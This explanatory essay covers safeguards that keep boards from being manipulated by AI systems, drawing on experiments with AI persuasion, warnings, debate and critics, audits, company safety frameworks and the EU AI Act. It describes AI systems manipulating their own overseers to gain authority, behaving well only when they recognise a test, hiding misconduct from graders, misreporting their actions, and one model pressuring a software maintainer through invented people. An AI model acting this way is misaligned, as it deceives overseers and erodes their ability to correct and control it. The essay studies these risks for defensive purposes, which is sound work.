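Many organisations require two people to approve a risky decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that two officials were more corrupt than one in a bribery game with 192 participants. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with a single official. With two officials deciding jointly, they succeeded 47% of the time if each official received the full bribe and 42% if the two shared it. If two officials would each agree to 25% of corrupt deals and decided independently, both would agree to only about 6%.

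Either official could have blocked a deal by holding out. Pairs who disagreed could exchange messages for a minute, and Schikora found that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others. Because pairs faced the same firms for ten rounds, returning a favour would bring more bribes, and pairs also seemed better at working this out.

People also lie more when they share the profit. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one person roll a die in private and report the number, then a partner did the same. If the numbers matched, each earned that many euros. Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds, but these pairs reported matches in 81.5%. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55%. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* mentions a replication that found a similar but smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty*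 (2021), which pools 87,771 decisions from many such experiments, found more joint lying when it paid more and no third party suffered.

Weisel and Shalvi also found that pairs lied less when one person's pay was fixed. When the second person received €1 whatever the result, the average pair reported 8.3 matches in 20 rounds instead of 16.3. That is still well above the 3.3 expected from honest reports, so some people lied purely to benefit their partner. Fixing the first person's pay instead worked about as well, which suggests that it helps if one of the two signatories has nothing to gain.

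To guard against an AI system, the second signatory also needs her own sources of information, because two honest people who read the same slanted briefing will probably both sign.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and it made no significant difference whether they were attributed to an AI model, attributed to a human expert or left unlabeled.

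Telling people what the machine is trying to do works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw only a label saying it was an AI, while others also saw its instructions, including one to conceal its goal. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them through flattery, brand promotion and other tactics. A separate program monitored the conversations and warned some of the participants while they were chatting.

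| What people saw | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| A label saying the chatbot was an AI | Opinions moved 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | Opinions moved 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| A warning at the moment of steering | 71.7% of steered recommendations followed | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a request for a written response | 71.7% of steered recommendations followed | 63.0%, which could be chance |

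The label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The warnings in *AI Watchdog* did change people's behavior, but without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged any manipulative replies.

A general warning can help protect people from AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with AI models instructed to change their minds. A short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side, cut the change in opinion by nearly half. Also telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall measurably, but the experiments did not test whether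 people also became more resistant to good arguments.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) found the largest reduction in the effect of manipulation. In its experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. For some of them, the screen marked manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant phrase and named the aim it might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim.

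But the screen could mark the chatbot's tactics only because the researchers used a plan the chatbot had written before each reply. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. A board facing a system with its own aims would have no such plan to read, unless interpretability research could recover one from inside the model. The board could still be given general warnings, but these left about half of the persuasive effect in place even with today's models.

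A board can also limit how much material the system sends it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models lost their persuasive advantage over coached debaters when held to human speed and message length. A two-page limit on briefings is easy to impose and doesn't require anyone to recognise manipulation, though the system would still choose which facts to include.

### A second AI as critic

Someone who can't judge an AI system's advice might be able to judge an argument between two systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. The human judges were not experts, and the researchers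 arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, left their accuracy at about 50%. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are real, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time does only slightly better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

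AI judges gained much less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority adopted the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong. The pattern reversed in more varied panels, which is a reason not to fill an oversight committee with copies of one model.

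In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge answers to programming problems and logic puzzles after a critic, free to agree or disagree, had assessed them. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

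A human board could make the same mistake by treating a critic's report as a reason to stop checking. It would do better to ask the critic for concrete evidence, such as a record that contradicts the briefing, and have someone look up that record. This is easier when the critic reports a faulty program than when it disputes a ten-year forecast. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which every oversight method tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger. Against a superintelligent system, people would also have to judge whether an equally able critic had a reason to expose it.

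### Rules the board sets before it hears the case

Before a system makes its case for more authority, a board can write down what would justify granting it. The director would then compare the evidence with that standard, which a moving argument about lost business would not change. An adviser who has to meet a strict standard must also offer more revealing tests. In the bribery experiment described earlier, the judges chose better when they formed a view before they saw any money.

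Making people commit to an answer or wait before they see an AI's recommendation has had mixed results in research on ordinary AI advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review experiments in which these methods made people rely less on bad recommendations. But in one experiment, in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

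Waiting periods help because persuasion fades. If a presentation's effect on directors faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect on political opinions did, a month's wait before the vote would remove more than half of it, provided the system didn't raise the subject again in the meantime. The wait also gives directors time to talk to outsiders. The delay is most harmful in a race with a competitor, which is also when a system has the best excuse for asking the board to skip it.

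The most useful rule is probably that someone else gathers the evidence. Suppose the company's auditor keeps the log of completed contracts and picks 300 at random to examine. If the system had mishandled at least 1% of them, the sample would include one or more bad contracts about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The system can't prepare for this check by guessing which contracts the auditor will choose, so a clean sample is evidence about its past work. It isn't evidence about what a patient system would do with more authority.

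Against a more capable adversary, such procedures should work better than warnings, because they don't require directors to win an argument or detect a trick. Secret ballots and stricter voting rules, which can raise the price of a bribe, have the same advantage. Their weakness is that people can waive them. If four of seven directors can suspend the waiting period at any meeting, a system that can win four votes doesn't have to wait. The rule is stronger if suspending it requires an outside body's consent or a second vote after the same waiting period.

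### Training, testing and company policies

Developers can also try to build systems that don't manipulate people. The newest Claude models' results in the UK institute's simulations suggest that training helps, unless the models behaved well only because the situation looked like a test. A superintelligent system might be very good at recognising tests, and training can reward a model for hiding misconduct from the people who grade it. Training is still the only defence that could make the others unnecessary, because a system that has no tendency to manipulate people is safe to listen to, however persuasive it is.

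In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The same version deals separately with models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A system that manipulated its own safety reviewers would combine the two risks.

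OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The April 2025 version dropped it because, OpenAI said, many persuasion risks did not meet its criteria. Among other things, a tracked risk must be measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its usage policies, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring for misuse.

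This reasoning suits election campaigns better than board votes, where a few minutes of persuasion can have consequences that are hard to reverse. Usage policies also bind customers, so they offer no protection from a system pursuing its own aims. OpenAI tests for some of the relevant behaviour under other headings. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra did badly when tested on reporting what it had done.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion because the company considered the capability too poorly understood. Anthropic's clearest rules on persuasion are in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The constitution allows Claude to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids it to use bribery or exploit psychological weaknesses to convince people. It also treats influence that Claude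 wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

These rules cover selective truth and appeals to greed more directly than the other two companies' frameworks do. But they only describe what Anthropic wants its training to achieve. Six months after their publication, Claude Mythos 5 used invented people to pressure a software maintainer.

### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5, whose bans have applied since February 2025, covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that manipulates people, if four conditions hold:

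1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, someone else or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A briefing full of true but slanted statements could qualify, because European Commission guidelines treat misleading information as potentially deceptive. Financial harm can count, even if nobody intended it. Proof would be difficult, though, because a regulator would have to show that the director would otherwise have voted differently, and that handing over authority was likely to cause significant harm before any had occurred. The word "purposefully" could also cause disputes over tactics that a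 system learned in training without anyone's knowledge.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. These vulnerabilities do not include greed, and the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of an economic situation. The ban might therefore protect an official in desperate need, but it would not protect a rich director who wants more. The first ban probably does not cover an open offer to her either, because she understands it and can make an informed decision, so ordinary bribery law would have to deal with it.

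Breaking these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That gives developers a strong reason to look for manipulation, but it doesn't deter the system. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market or into use. Article 5 might therefore not cover a model that manipulated its developer's reviewers into releasing it, since the manipulation would happen before release.

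The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing this threat. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation, decide how much risk is acceptable, apply safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. The code's description of the risk includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. OpenAI signed the code and so has agreed to assess harmful manipulation, although it no longer tracks that risk under its own framework.

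Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that Article 50 began to apply on the same day. It requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this kind of label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The two researchers suggest also requiring disclosure of what a persuasive system is trying to achieve, in a binding form that auditors can check. That would expose a company that had secretly told its chatbot to persuade people, but a company can't disclose an aim it doesn't know its system has.
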